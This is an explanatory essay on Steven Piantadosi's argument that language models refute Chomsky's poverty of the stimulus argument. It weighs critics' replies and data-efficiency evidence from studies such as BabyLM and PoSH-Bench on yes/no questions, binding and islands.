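# Steven Piantadosi on language models and the poverty of the stimulus argument

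## What is the poverty of the stimulus argument, and how does Piantadosi say language models answer it?

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict words in text. Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that they have shown that a learner can learn grammar from the statistics of language, without the inborn grammatical knowledge that Noam Chomsky and his followers have long thought necessary.

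Piantadosi argues against the poverty of the stimulus argument, which Chomsky set out in the 1960s and which became a foundation of generative linguistics, the tradition he began. According to the argument, the language a child hears (the "stimulus") is too "poor" to teach the child everything they end up knowing about language. Chomsky concluded that children are born with part of grammar, called "Universal Grammar", which consists of constraints specific to language that limit which grammars a child will consider.

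The rough outline below combines two numbered versions of the argument, one from *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) and one from *Innateness and Language*, the philosopher Gabe Dupre's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

1. A child has to find the right grammar among many possible ones.
2. The sentences the child hears are finite, noisy and sometimes misleading, and many grammars fit them.
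3. Children reliably settle on the right grammar anyway.
4. General-purpose learning, of the kind people also use outside language, could not pick out that grammar from those sentences.
5. So something inborn guides children to it.
6. That inborn something is specific to language.

The conclusion is that children are born with constraints specifically for learning language. Dupre points out that step 6 needs a separate defence, since steps 1 to 5 would also be true if the innate constraints were general habits of mind. He also notes that nobody in the dispute now believes in a blank slate. Chomsky's opponents accept that people have many innate mechanisms for spotting patterns and reading other people's intentions, and deny only that any of them exist specifically for language.

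### One sentence, two rules

The standard example is the English yes/no question, which a speaker forms by putting an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "is" or "can") at the front of the sentence. Piantadosi uses the sentence "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain", which has two candidates, the "is" of "is being repaired" and the "is" of "is out in the rain". One possible rule goes by word order and fronts whichever auxiliary comes first. A structure-dependent rule instead goes by how phrases are nested and fronts the auxiliary of the main clause.

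| Rule | From "The accordion is out in the rain" | From "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" |
|---|---|---|
| Front the first auxiliary | Is the accordion out in the rain? | Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain? (ungrammatical) |
| Front the main clause's auxiliary | Is the accordion out in the rain? (the same question) | Is the accordion that is being repaired out in the rain? |

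In the simple sentence the first auxiliary is also the main one, so both rules give the same question. A child could hear any number of such questions and still have no reason to prefer either rule. The rules give different questions only when the subject contains an extra auxiliary. Counting words can't fix the word-order rule, because a subject can be any length ("the man who is taller than the man who is short").

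Chomsky thought the word-order rule was the simpler of the two, so a learner with no special preparation should try it and say things like "Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?" According to Dupre, children never make that mistake. Chomsky also supposed that a person might go for years without hearing a sentence that shows which rule is right. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier count by Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang, who found that such sentences make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children. Yang and colleagues' own figure is 0.22%, or about one in 450. Yet in 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama found that children from about four years and seven months consistently applied the structure-dependent rule. Even at one sentence in a thousand, a young child who hears ten million words or more would hear a fair number of these sentences, so the argument depends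 on what a child could learn from few examples rather than from none.

Questions are only one instance of the argument. English speakers know that "What will Selim sell his car and?" is ungrammatical, though nobody ever told them so and they presumably never heard anyone try it. Linguists use the term "islands" for the parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of. Dupre stresses that an opponent must answer the argument for every construction to which it can be applied, and for every child.

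### Learning by prediction

Piantadosi's answer starts from how language models learn. Given the words "Is the accordion that", a model assigns a probability to each word that could come next. The less probable it made the true next word, the larger its error, which is usually measured as the negative logarithm of that word's probability. In base 2, a probability of one half gives an error of one bit, and a probability of one eighth gives an error of three bits. The training program uses calculus to find which way to shift each parameter to reduce the error, shifts them all a little, and moves on to the next word. A typical large model goes through hundreds of billions of words or word pieces this way, and no one enters any rules of grammar by hand.

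Language models learn grammar because it helps them predict the next word. After "She bought the accordion that is being repaired", a full stop is likely, but after "The accordion that is being repaired", the sentence still needs a main verb. Older models that looked back only four words could not distinguish these cases, because the last four words are the same. Current models have an attention mechanism, which lets a prediction depend on words much further back. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi (2024) thinks this is probably what distinguishes them from their most popular predecessors. He credits the idea of learning grammar through prediction to Jeffrey Elman, who showed in 1990 that a small network could discover pieces of linguistic structure just by predicting text.

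Chomsky once argued against statistical learning by saying that no child could set a billion parameters in a childhood of a hundred million seconds. Piantadosi replies that the parameters are not independent. Hearing one sentence with the subject before the verb can shift millions of them at once, and a learner does not need to set each one exactly.

He also wants to block the complaint that fitting parameters is mere curve-fitting, with no theory in it. Imagine a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens with distance r as 1/r or as 1/r². The physicist can write one formula that contains both laws:

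F(r, α) = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

and then find the α that makes the measurements most probable. An α near 1 favours the first law and an α near 0 the second, so fitting the parameter simply is comparing the theories. A language model, on this account, does the same over an enormous space of possible theories of language, with the difference that nobody wrote the candidates in beforehand. It can be hard to read off which theory won. Piantadosi rewrites his formula as α(r − 1) + 1 divided by log((eʳ)ʳ), which is algebraically the same thing and looks like nothing in particular. Billions of connection weights are far worse.

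The analogy is a good one, and it also shows the difficulty Chomsky had in mind. At r = 1, both laws give a force of 1 for any α. A physicist who measured only at that distance would learn nothing about α, and the fitted value would depend on where the fitting started and on any preference built into the method, that is, on its inductive bias. Simple questions are like measurements at r = 1 because they fit both candidate rules. Piantadosi therefore needs the rest of the language to provide evidence that distinguishes the rules, either directly, through questions like the one about the accordion, or indirectly, through related constructions that show how English nests its phrases.

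### The argument from success

Piantadosi posted the first draft of *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* on LingBuzz, an online archive for linguistics, in March 2023. That summer he added a postscript answering critics. The final version came out in July 2024 as a chapter in a volume honouring the linguist Dan Everett.

Generative linguists held that grammar could not be learned from sentences alone. Some presented this as close to a theorem, in a line of work going back to a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold. Legate and Charles Yang called the innateness of language "not really a hypothesis" but "an empirical conclusion". These linguists all thought a learner must start with certain constraints, such as principles for what a pronoun can refer to or limits on where a question word can come from. Engineers built none of these constraints into language models, yet the models,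 in Piantadosi's words, "capture almost all key phenomena". He concludes that the constraints were not necessary and that the supposed proof of impossibility "turned out to be wrong".

To support the middle premise, Piantadosi cites SyntaxGym, a standard set of grammatical tests, on which a variant of the 2019 model GPT-2 scored nearly 90%. He remarks that no generative theory had been entered. The score is strong evidence of broad competence, though "almost all" is generous. Yang and colleagues cite later work in which models handled many islands but missed known exceptions to them, such as "Which letter did she burn without reading?" Piantadosi's argument can survive some gaps of this kind, because refuting a claim of impossibility only requires models to master a good part of what linguists said was out of reach.

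Piantadosi also proposes an answer to how people learn that a sentence is ungrammatical without being told. He says children don't say "The dog is believed is hungry" because the best theory of the sentences they do encounter does not permit it. When a model learns by prediction, a string's absence becomes a kind of evidence against it, because the probabilities of all possible continuations must add up to one. Any probability the model assigns to strings that never occur is taken from strings that do, which increases its error.

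The accordion example is mainly about hierarchy. Piantadosi grants that the models could have learned rules based on word order, but he thinks the data push them strongly towards hierarchical structure instead. He points to studies in which researchers used the internal states of trained networks to recover tree diagrams much like those linguists draw by hand. He also cites Amy Perfors and colleagues, who in 2011 compared candidate grammars on speech to children and found that a hierarchical one did best. Yang and colleagues are less impressed by that older statistical work, which they say succeeds on the surface but fails to generalize across sentence types.

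As a demonstration, in early 2023 Piantadosi gave ChatGPT the accordion sentence and asked it for a single question about whether the accordion is in the rain. It returned "Is the accordion that is being repaired out in the rain?" He then asked for ten different questions. None of the ten fronts the wrong auxiliary, although a couple could be read as questions about whether the repair is happening in the rain.

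This shows that a system built on text prediction can produce the structure-dependent form for a sentence it is unlikely to have seen, and Piantadosi reports first responses, so he did not pick the best of many. It shows little about how the system acquired the ability. The instruction includes the words "if the accordion is in the rain", which largely reveals which "is" matters. The training text ran to hundreds of billions of words, enough to contain many questions with exactly this structure even if they are rare, along with linguists' discussions of them. ChatGPT had also been trained further on human feedback, so it did not learn from prediction alone. A single sentence also gives no error rate. Piantadosi refers readers to more rigorous experiments, and when critics produced sentences that models get wrong, he replied that single sentences cannot decide between theories, which must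 also apply to the accordion sentence.

Piantadosi also concludes from this that the puzzle about which "is" to move makes no sense unless questions are derived from statements. A model that predicts words need not derive one from the other. But his conclusion seems too quick to me. Even if questions aren't derived from statements, a learner still has to find out that "Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?" is ungrammatical.

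### Does the same behaviour mean the same mechanism?

One of the first replies was a single page by Rawski and Baumont, "Modern language models refute nothing". They accused Piantadosi of the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A model that worked the way people do would behave as they do, but the fact that language models behave as people do doesn't show that they work the same way. Rawski and Baumont also gave an example from astronomy, which Fulton (2023) recounts in *Language Models, Theory, and Tools*. The old Earth-centred model predicted the planets' paths well, while the Sun-centred theory "predicted worse, yet explained far more".

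Piantadosi accepts the logical point but says it doesn't matter, because his argument was never deductive and very little in science is. People believe in thermodynamics because it predicts what steam engines do, and nobody calls that a fallacy. He agrees that simplicity and explanation count alongside prediction, but adds that physicists test their theories against data and rival theories, which he thinks generative linguists have mostly avoided doing.

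Piantadosi is right about induction in general. But evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first. If a child with an innate grammar and a child without one would both end up saying "Is the accordion that is being repaired out in the rain?", then we can't tell which kind of child we have from the fact that a model says it too. A language model therefore needs more than good output to support it as a theory of the human mind, and Piantadosi accepts that nobody yet knows how the models do what they do.

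A learner that acquired a language without built-in constraints would refute the claim that no learner can, even if it worked nothing like a person. But in a 2026 addition to his entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Innateness and Language*, Dupre argues that the poverty of the stimulus concerns what people know about their language, and that what they say is only evidence of that knowledge. On his view, a model that tells good questions from bad in some other way has not learned the thing in dispute. Evidence from inside the networks could answer this objection. Researchers look for a representation of, say, grammatical number, alter it, and check whether the model's choices change to match. Dupre also reads Piantadosi as making a bolder claim, that people do not know the rules generative linguists attribute to them. In that case, Dupre says, Piantadosi needs another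 explanation of the facts, including islands, that led linguists to posit those rules.

### No amount of input, or not a child's input?

How well language models answer the argument depends largely on which version is meant. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) distinguish two claims that people in this debate often conflate. The strong claim is that no amount of exposure to language would be enough, by itself, for a learner to acquire the syntax that children acquire. The developmental claim is that the language children actually get is not enough. The strong claim has less support among generative linguists than it once did, but it still appears in a popular textbook by Andrew Carnie, whose "proof" that parts of syntax must be innate is one of the arguments Piantadosi attacks.

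Piantadosi's argument works against the strong claim, because "no amount" is a universal statement and one success is enough to refute it. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, likewise judges that the models plausibly undermine it. The argument does not refute the developmental claim, because the models he discusses were trained on thousands of times more words than a child hears. Step 4 of the numbered argument above is about the sentences a child hears, and ChatGPT learned from different ones.

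Piantadosi softened his wording between the preprint and the book. He opened the abstract on LingBuzz by saying that the rise of these models "undermines virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language" put forward by generative linguists. In the published abstract, he replaced that sentence with a statement that he will describe why the models "undermine strong claims for the innateness of language". He also cut the word "entire" from a line about bypassing Chomsky's theoretical framework. The softer version is closer to what the argument supports, but Millière quotes the stronger one, and the title still includes "refute". In the body of the chapter, Piantadosi writes that the models "essentially lay this issue to rest", then says in the next sentence that it will be important to see how well they do on human-sized datasets.

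## Does the gap in training data defeat his conclusion?

Children have heard a few tens of millions of words by the time they can ask "Is the accordion that is being repaired out in the rain?" A model like ChatGPT is trained on hundreds of billions. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, argue that this difference defeats Piantadosi's conclusion. They write that Chomsky wanted to explain how children learn so much from so little. At about age three, most children have a vocabulary of under a thousand words, yet their sentences largely follow the grammar of the people around them. In their view, a machine that learns grammar from thousands of times more language has done something different, so its success leaves children's learning unexplained.

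They make the same point about the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. GPT-4 scored better than about 88% of test takers, but those people had not read trillions of sentences first, so its score does not explain how people answer the questions.

The strong claim still fails despite this objection, but the objection does show that we can't infer from ChatGPT's success that a child's own input is enough.

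### How large is the gap?

Kodner and colleagues put a child's input at no more than about 10 million words a year, or 50 million by age five. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 6,000 times as many. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, put GPT-3's input at about 200 billion whole words, which lowers the ratio to 4,000.

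Developers have since trained models on much more text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, four of which were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion. A child hearing 10 million words a year would need 3.3 million years to hear that much.

The number of words a child hears is uncertain. Yang and colleagues cite three sets of estimates for the first five years: 15 to 55 million words, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million.

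| Words a child hears by age five | GPT-3's input (300 billion tokens) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's input (33 trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million (lowest estimate) | 50,000 times as much | 5.5 million times as much |
| 50 million (10 million a year) | 6,000 times | 660,000 times |
| 60 million (highest estimate) | 5,000 times | 550,000 times |

In the published chapter, Piantadosi calls the size of the datasets "likely the most important limitation" of current models as accounts of how children acquire language. He says the datasets are at least a few thousand times larger than a child's input, and adds that the models learn from internet text rather than from speech to children. Kodner and colleagues' claim that he "is not concerned by this discrepancy" is therefore wrong, at least about the published chapter.

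But the table compares what children hear with what companies chose to train their models on, and the relevant figure is how much text a model needs for grammar alone. Companies were not trying to find that minimum. Piantadosi points out that they use all the data they can find because it helps with reasoning and long conversations. The GPT-2 variant that did so well on SyntaxGym came before any of the training sets in the trillions, so most of the growth since then can't have been necessary for grammar of that standard.

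### How much of the data is for grammar?

Piantadosi mainly replies that most of the data teaches meaning and knowledge of the world, and that his critics treat it as known that the models need all of it for syntax. He relies on an experiment by Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) with RoBERTa, a 2019 model that learns by guessing hidden words. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* compares the standard version of RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, with versions trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and online books.

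They tested each version in several ways. In one test, they froze the model and trained a small separate program to identify grammatical features, such as parts of speech, from its internal states. In another, they used BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, and counted how often the model assigned the higher probability to the grammatical sentence. They also trained the models further on tasks that require understanding a text, such as answering questions about a passage.

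| What the models had to do | Where they improved |
|---|---|
| Encode syntactic features internally | About 90% of the gain by 10 million words |
| Choose the right agreement ("dogs bark", not "dogs barks") | Nearly all of the gain between 1 and 10 million words |
| Handle question words and islands | 90% of the gain between 1 and 100 million words |
| Work out a pronoun's referent from common sense | A clear rise only between 1 and 30 billion words |
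| Understand a text | Fastest after 1 billion words on most tasks, with little sign of levelling off at 30 billion |

With 100 million words, the models came within 9 points of people on BLiMP, and 300 times as much text added only 6 points. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a GPT-2 model trained on 42 million words did about as well on a syntax benchmark as a similar model trained on a hundred times the data. Piantadosi is therefore right that most of the training data is not for syntax. On this evidence, the data gap for much of grammar shrinks from a factor of thousands to roughly two.

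A factor of two still matters because the models were slow to learn question words and islands, which are closer to what the poverty of the stimulus argument is about. They learned agreement quickly, but agreement is everywhere in English. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which children respect some islands as early as age three, after perhaps 30 million words. Kodner and colleagues similarly object to treating 100 million words as child-sized. That is roughly a ten-year-old's input, and English-speaking children show many of the major constructions within three or four years.

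Kodner and colleagues also doubt the test. They found that in two thirds of BLiMP's items on subject-verb agreement, the subject is right next to the verb. The rest have another noun in between, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", but the verb always agrees with the first noun. A model with the rule "agree with the first noun" would get every item right even if it hadn't learned how phrases nest. This is the accordion problem again, except that here the test fails to distinguish the two rules. The criticism doesn't apply to the measurements of internal states, which didn't use BLiMP. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that those measurements have another weakness, since a model may encode a feature without using it.

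Some of the same researchers had already found signs of this in *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020). They gave RoBERTa models classification tasks whose examples fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one, then checked which rule the models went on to follow. The models began to lean towards grammatical rules only after training on between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Even the lower figure is 20 times what a child hears by age five. The models did these tasks after their main training, so the results don't show directly how a model treats ordinary sentences. But Chomsky's argument is about how a learner chooses between two rules that fit the same examples, and in that respect this result weakens Piantadosi's case more than the learning curves strengthen it.

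His other evidence comes from *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019), which estimates how many bits an adult must have learned about English. The estimate is meant to be accurate only to an order of magnitude.

For syntax they counted the ways of grouping the words of a sentence into pairs within pairs. Three words allow two groupings, so knowing that the right one is "Bill [met John]" and not "[Bill met] John" takes one bit. The number of groupings for a sentence of n + 1 words is the Catalan number

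C(n) = (2n)! / (n! · (n + 1)!)

which rises to 16,796 for eleven words, or about 14 bits. They added up the bits for 111 textbook sentences chosen to span the interesting constructions of English and got 697. Halving the sentence lengths gave a lower bound of 134 bits, and doubling the total gave an upper bound of 1,394.

For word meaning, they assumed 40,000 words and idioms, each located in a space of 300 dimensions of meaning. They used a database of related words to estimate how precisely a speaker must place each one, and chose about one bit per dimension. That makes 12 million bits, about 17,000 times the figure for syntax. Their upper bound is 40 million. For the lower bound, they assumed that a child is born with all 40,000 concepts and only has to learn which word goes with which concept. Even that takes about 554,000 bits, roughly 400 times their highest figure for syntax.

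The contrast is large enough to hold even if the assumptions are quite inaccurate. It fits the learning curves and makes it plausible that a learner who needs billions of words needs them mostly for meaning. But the calculation measures how much information a child ends up with, and even a small amount can be hard to learn. Choosing between the two rules for the accordion question takes a single bit, which a million simple questions would not provide. Piantadosi says in his postscript that each bit of information in the data can halve the set of likely hypotheses. This is true of sentences that distinguish between the hypotheses, but the calculation doesn't measure how often a child hears such sentences. It also omits some grammatical knowledge. Knowing how to group the words correctly in "Selim will sell his car and his bike" is not enough to know that "What will Selim sell his car and?"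 is ungrammatical.

Mollica and Piantadosi themselves note that a few hundred bits is about what some nativist theories of syntax propose, and that 697 bits still leave around 10²¹⁰ possible systems. They suggest that if anything specific to language is innate, it most likely helps with word meanings.

### What children have besides words

Children also see and handle things, hear intonation, and talk with people who answer them. Piantadosi argues that if language models have trouble learning meaning from text alone, this is little evidence about children, who can learn it from these other sources.

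This is a fair reason not to count all 300 billion tokens against the models. The argument can't depend too heavily on vision, because blind children also acquire language, as Yang and colleagues note, though they still have touch, intonation and conversation. It also explains only why a model might need more text than a child to learn meaning, and gives no reason to think that a child's input is enough to learn syntax.

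Other sources might help with syntax too. A child who can see the accordion getting wet has a good idea of what "Is the accordion that is being repaired out in the rain?" means, and so of which "is" has moved. If such help turned out to be essential, children might need no innate grammar, but they would not be learning grammar from the statistics of language alone. Researchers can't work out from first principles how much text seeing the accordion could replace. They would have to train models on the same child-sized text with and without pictures, or with and without someone to talk to, and compare them.

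### Models that don't exist yet

If a model does badly on child-sized input, Piantadosi answers that current models provide only "a lower bound on what is possible", because the methods are young and will improve. He takes this from Warstadt and Bowman, who argue that a model's successes are more informative than its failures. If a model with no advantage over a child learns some piece of grammar, a child could learn it in the same way. But a model may fail because it lacks something a child has, such as senses or social interaction.

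The reasoning is sound, but the famous models don't meet its condition. Warstadt and Bowman want models with no substantial advantage over children, and they name the quantity of text as a huge advantage of current ones. By their standard, we can't draw conclusions about children from ChatGPT's success. They also reported in 2022 that models trained without the extra text fell below human level on key tests of grammar. Because model performance is only a lower bound, those failures don't by themselves refute Piantadosi, but he still has no success to cite.

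Kodner and colleagues object that a success means little if the test has shortcuts or if the model works nothing like a person. They consider a failure the firmer result, since it shows that this model, trained in this way, is not a good model of human learning. They concede that a failure does not rule out neural networks as a class, which is most of what Piantadosi needs here, so the two sides are closer than they sound. Treating existing models as a lower bound can't be the whole defence, however, because no failure of an existing model could count against models that nobody has built.

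Piantadosi does make a falsifiable prediction. On whether models can learn from little data, he writes, "I'll preregister a prediction of yes, with small architectural tweaks". He has in mind built-in biases, better training methods, or perhaps memory limits like a child's. He doesn't say how much syntax the model must learn, or which tweaks are too big to count as small. This matters because a few lines of code could build in a preference for rules about phrases, which Kodner and colleagues would call a form of Universal Grammar.

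In 2023 Kodner and colleagues also doubted that anyone would do the work. Researchers were rewarded for performance, which had come from scale, and training data had grown about a hundredfold between BERT, which was trained on 3.3 billion tokens, and GPT-3. They thought "nothing short of a paradigm shift" would turn researchers towards smaller datasets, though they hoped to see it happen. They were right about the leading developers, as DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are another hundredfold increase. But the prediction can be tested without those companies, because a model that reads only 10 million words is cheap to train. Academic researchers have run the BabyLM Challenge for such models every year since 2023. So far the prediction looks half right. Yang and colleagues found that models could learn some of the disputed constructions from 10 million words, but less efficiently than children,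 and the extra biases the researchers tried did not consistently help.

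## How much grammar do models learn from child-sized input?

Researchers usually test a small model's grammar with minimal pairs, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". They multiply the probabilities that the model gives to the words in each sentence, and count the pair as correct if the grammatical sentence is more probable. Random guessing would score 50%, so a model that scores 56% has learned very little.

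The two sentences have to be nearly identical because a sentence's probability depends mostly on what it is about. A model may well assign a higher probability to "Mary like her bike" than to a grammatical sentence about an accordion. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, mention the complaint that pairing the sentences makes the test too easy, since people can judge a sentence without comparing it with another.

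A bigger problem is that models can pass tests of grammar by using shortcuts. Detecting that "Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?" is odd doesn't require understanding nested phrases, because the words "that being repaired" hardly ever occur together. Even a simple model that looks back only four words could do it. Researchers therefore often train such a model for comparison, and on one of the tests below it scores higher than the neural network.

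### The BabyLM Challenge

In the BabyLM Challenge's two main tracks, researchers train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Since 2025, the rules have also limited competition entries to ten passes through the text. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, justify the limit by noting that entries with more computing power had been scoring higher, and that children do not hear everything hundreds of times. The organisers supply a corpus, though entrants may use other text. In the 100-million-word version for 2026, about 28 million words come from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children. Most of the rest is children's books, film subtitles and Simple English Wikipedia.

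These are some of the scores on BLiMP's minimal pairs:

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, a standard next-word predictor | 66% | 75% |
| GPT-BERT (2024), no limit on passes | 81% | 86% |
| GPT-BERT, at most ten passes | 72% | 79% |
| RecursiveGPT (2026), at most ten passes | 72% | 81% |

GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to guess hidden ones, won the 2024 BabyLM challenge. It scored 86% on BLiMP, close to the human baseline of nearly 90%. That baseline is how often 20 paid judges individually agreed with BLiMP's answers; their combined verdicts agreed 96% of the time. But only a third of GPT-BERT's training text came from the BabyLM corpus. The rest was educational web pages and AI-written text, and Bazin and colleagues calculate that transcribed speech made up about 19% of the total.

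The original GPT-BERT also went through its training text more than ten times. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) reports 71.7% and 79.3% for later versions that kept to the ten-pass limit. Those scores are for GPT-BERT working only as a next-word predictor, so the limit may not explain the whole drop. Bazin and colleagues give 81% for the smaller model in the body of their paper but 71% in a table, probably because the figures belong to different versions.

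Scores under the limit have hardly changed since. Gülbahar and colleagues' own RecursiveGPT, which applies one layer repeatedly instead of stacking many different ones, reached 72.2% and 80.7%. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports 71.2% on 10 million words for a smaller model. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports 80.75% as the best English score in the new multilingual track at the time of writing. Edman and Fraser's *Qwenfant* (2026) was in first place in that track at the time of submission, partly because they had a large language model summarise and translate the training text. That is sensible in a competition, but children don't learn from text processed this way.

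In the first BabyLM challenge, the organisers also tested whether models preferred grammatical rules to superficial ones. RoBERTa had needed at least a billion words to start doing so on the same test. On a scale from −1 (always superficial) to 1 (always grammatical), the winning entry scored −0.01 after 10 million words and 0.10 after 100 million. Most other entries scored below zero.

### PoSH-Bench

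BLiMP mostly covers grammar that children hear all the time. Yang and colleagues built PoSH-Bench to test four constructions that linguists use in poverty of the stimulus arguments. It has 4,500 minimal pairs, such as these:

| Construction | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Will the man who the boy did see leave? | Did the man who the boy see will leave? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
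| Binding (what "herself" can refer to) | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

The last pair is based on the fact that English speakers can say "Who do you want to laugh?", meaning "Which person should laugh?", but can't shorten "want to" to "wanna" in that question.

Yang and colleagues made training corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words, to match the range that children hear by age five, and a larger one of 100 million. About three quarters of the text in the smaller corpora is transcribed speech. In the largest, 38% is transcribed speech, and 22 million words come from TinyStories, a set of AI-written children's stories. So the step from 50 to 100 million words changes the kind of text as well as the amount.

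They then removed the direct evidence from copies of the three smaller corpora. For yes/no questions, they deleted every question with a relative clause in its subject, such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" For binding, they deleted every sentence in which at least two nouns or pronouns came before a word like "herself". For each construction, they checked 1,000 of the remaining sentences most likely to contain direct evidence that the deletion had missed. They found none for questions and six useful examples for binding. For islands and "wanna", they had nothing to delete, because grammatical sentences don't directly show that "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is wrong.

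The table below gives average scores for three transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) at each size. It also includes results that Yang and colleagues collected from earlier experiments on children.

| Construction | 10 million words, evidence removed | 50 million words, evidence removed | 100 million words, unfiltered | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 56% | 54% | 52% | 38% up to 4 years 7 months, then 80% |
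| Binding | 53% | 65% | 73% | 57.5% at 4, 89.4% at 6 |
| Islands, all types | 68% | 72% | 82% | see the next two rows |
| Islands like "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" | 74% | 91% | 94% | 67% at 3, 78% at 4 |
| Islands like "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" | 37% | 42% | 65% | 55% at 3, 93% at 4 to 5 |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 85% | 92% | no comparable figure |

The children's percentages measure something different from the models' because children had to produce questions or act out sentences, while the models chose between two sentences. A child who produces the right question 38% of the time is not doing worse than chance, because the child could have said more than two things. The wrong answers also need not come from fronting the wrong auxiliary, an error Dupre says children never make. We can still compare the direction of change. Children improve quickly between about four and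 six, but the models don't improve at all on yes/no questions.

### Questions like the one about the accordion

The yes/no question result is the worst for Piantadosi. Models trained on 100 million words had a score not significantly different from chance. When Yang and colleagues put the direct evidence back at its natural rate, the 10-million-word models scored 55%, about the same as without it, so the failure can't simply be due to the deleted sentences.

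Even the 56% may not reflect any knowledge of how phrases nest. A model that looks back only four words scored 61% after training on the same 10 million words. It can't represent a relative clause of any length, but it can assign a low probability to a run of words like "boy see will leave". The pairs are solvable with enough text. The original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79%, and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored over 96% on each type of question, although it was tested differently, with a multiple-choice prompt.

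In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues tested more directly which of Chomsky's two rules models learn. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes one word at a time, on a little under 10 million words of CHILDES. They then trained the models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both rules, and tested them on statements where the rules give different answers, such as "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike". A model that follows the structure-dependent rule should start the question with "Does", while one that fronts the first auxiliary should start it with "Doesn't".

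According to Bazin and colleagues' scores, the transformer favoured the structure-dependent rule in 26% of cases and the LSTM in 15%. (Elsewhere, their review reverses the preference by mistake.) This is a stronger result than a score near 50% would be, because the models had learned a rule and it was usually the wrong one. Chomsky predicted this result for a learner with no special preparation.

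Piantadosi could object to having models turn statements into questions, since he doubts that people do this. Yang and colleagues cite later studies in which models did better when they learned by predicting words, trained for longer, or also learned what the sentences meant, but most of those successes came from artificial data. PoSH-Bench doesn't involve turning statements into questions, and the models tested on it also did badly on questions.

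### Binding, islands and "wanna"

The models did learn something about binding without direct evidence. On pairs like "The boy said the girl likes herself", they scored 61% after 10 million words and 80% after 50 million. But a model could get this example right by matching "herself" to the nearest noun. On pairs like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", where the subject contains another noun, the models scored 50% after 50 million words and only 55% after 100 million. The overall score of 73% averages the first type, which the models had nearly mastered, with the second, which they had barely begun to learn.

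Islands are better evidence for Piantadosi. With 50 million words, the PoSH-Bench models scored 91% on islands like "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", and the four-word model did much worse on islands overall. But the PoSH-Bench models scored below chance on islands inside relative clauses, which children handle well by four or five. The successes may also depend on the test. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chi-Yun Chang and colleagues, whose models failed on a stricter test to learn two kinds of island from 10 to 100 million words of BabyLM text, including the kind on which the PoSH-Bench models scored 91%.

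The high scores on "wanna" are less informative. "Who do you wanna laugh?" is five words long, so a model that looks back four words can take in the whole sentence. Such a model scored 77% when trained on 10 million words, almost the same as the transformer. The original GPT-2 scored 44% despite its much larger training set. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because "wanna" is rare in written text, so success may depend more on having seen the word than on general knowledge of questions.

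### The dispute over wh-questions

Piantadosi relies partly on work by Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy, who argued in a 2024 paper that neural networks can learn how English uses question words like "who" and "what", including islands. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", "who" is a filler that belongs in the gap after "with". Fillers and gaps need each other, so "I know who you talked with Mary yesterday", which has no gap, and "I know that you talked with yesterday", which has no filler, are both ungrammatical. The networks in the paper could handle simple cases like these.

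Later in 2024, Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, accepted that the networks could do this but tested them on two harder constructions:

- A **parasitic gap** is a gap inside an island that becomes acceptable because there is another gap outside it. "Which article did you file without reading?" is fine, with "which article" understood after both "file" and "reading". "Which article did you file the report without reading?" is not, because the first gap has gone.
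- **Across-the-board movement** takes the same phrase out of both halves of a coordination. "Which article did you file and read?" is fine, but "Which article did you file and read the report?" is not, because only the first half has a gap.

These sentences are a good test of whether a model has learned more than a list of places where gaps are unlikely. A model that only avoids gaps after "without" would reject the grammatical sentence "Which article did you file without reading?" along with the ungrammatical ones.

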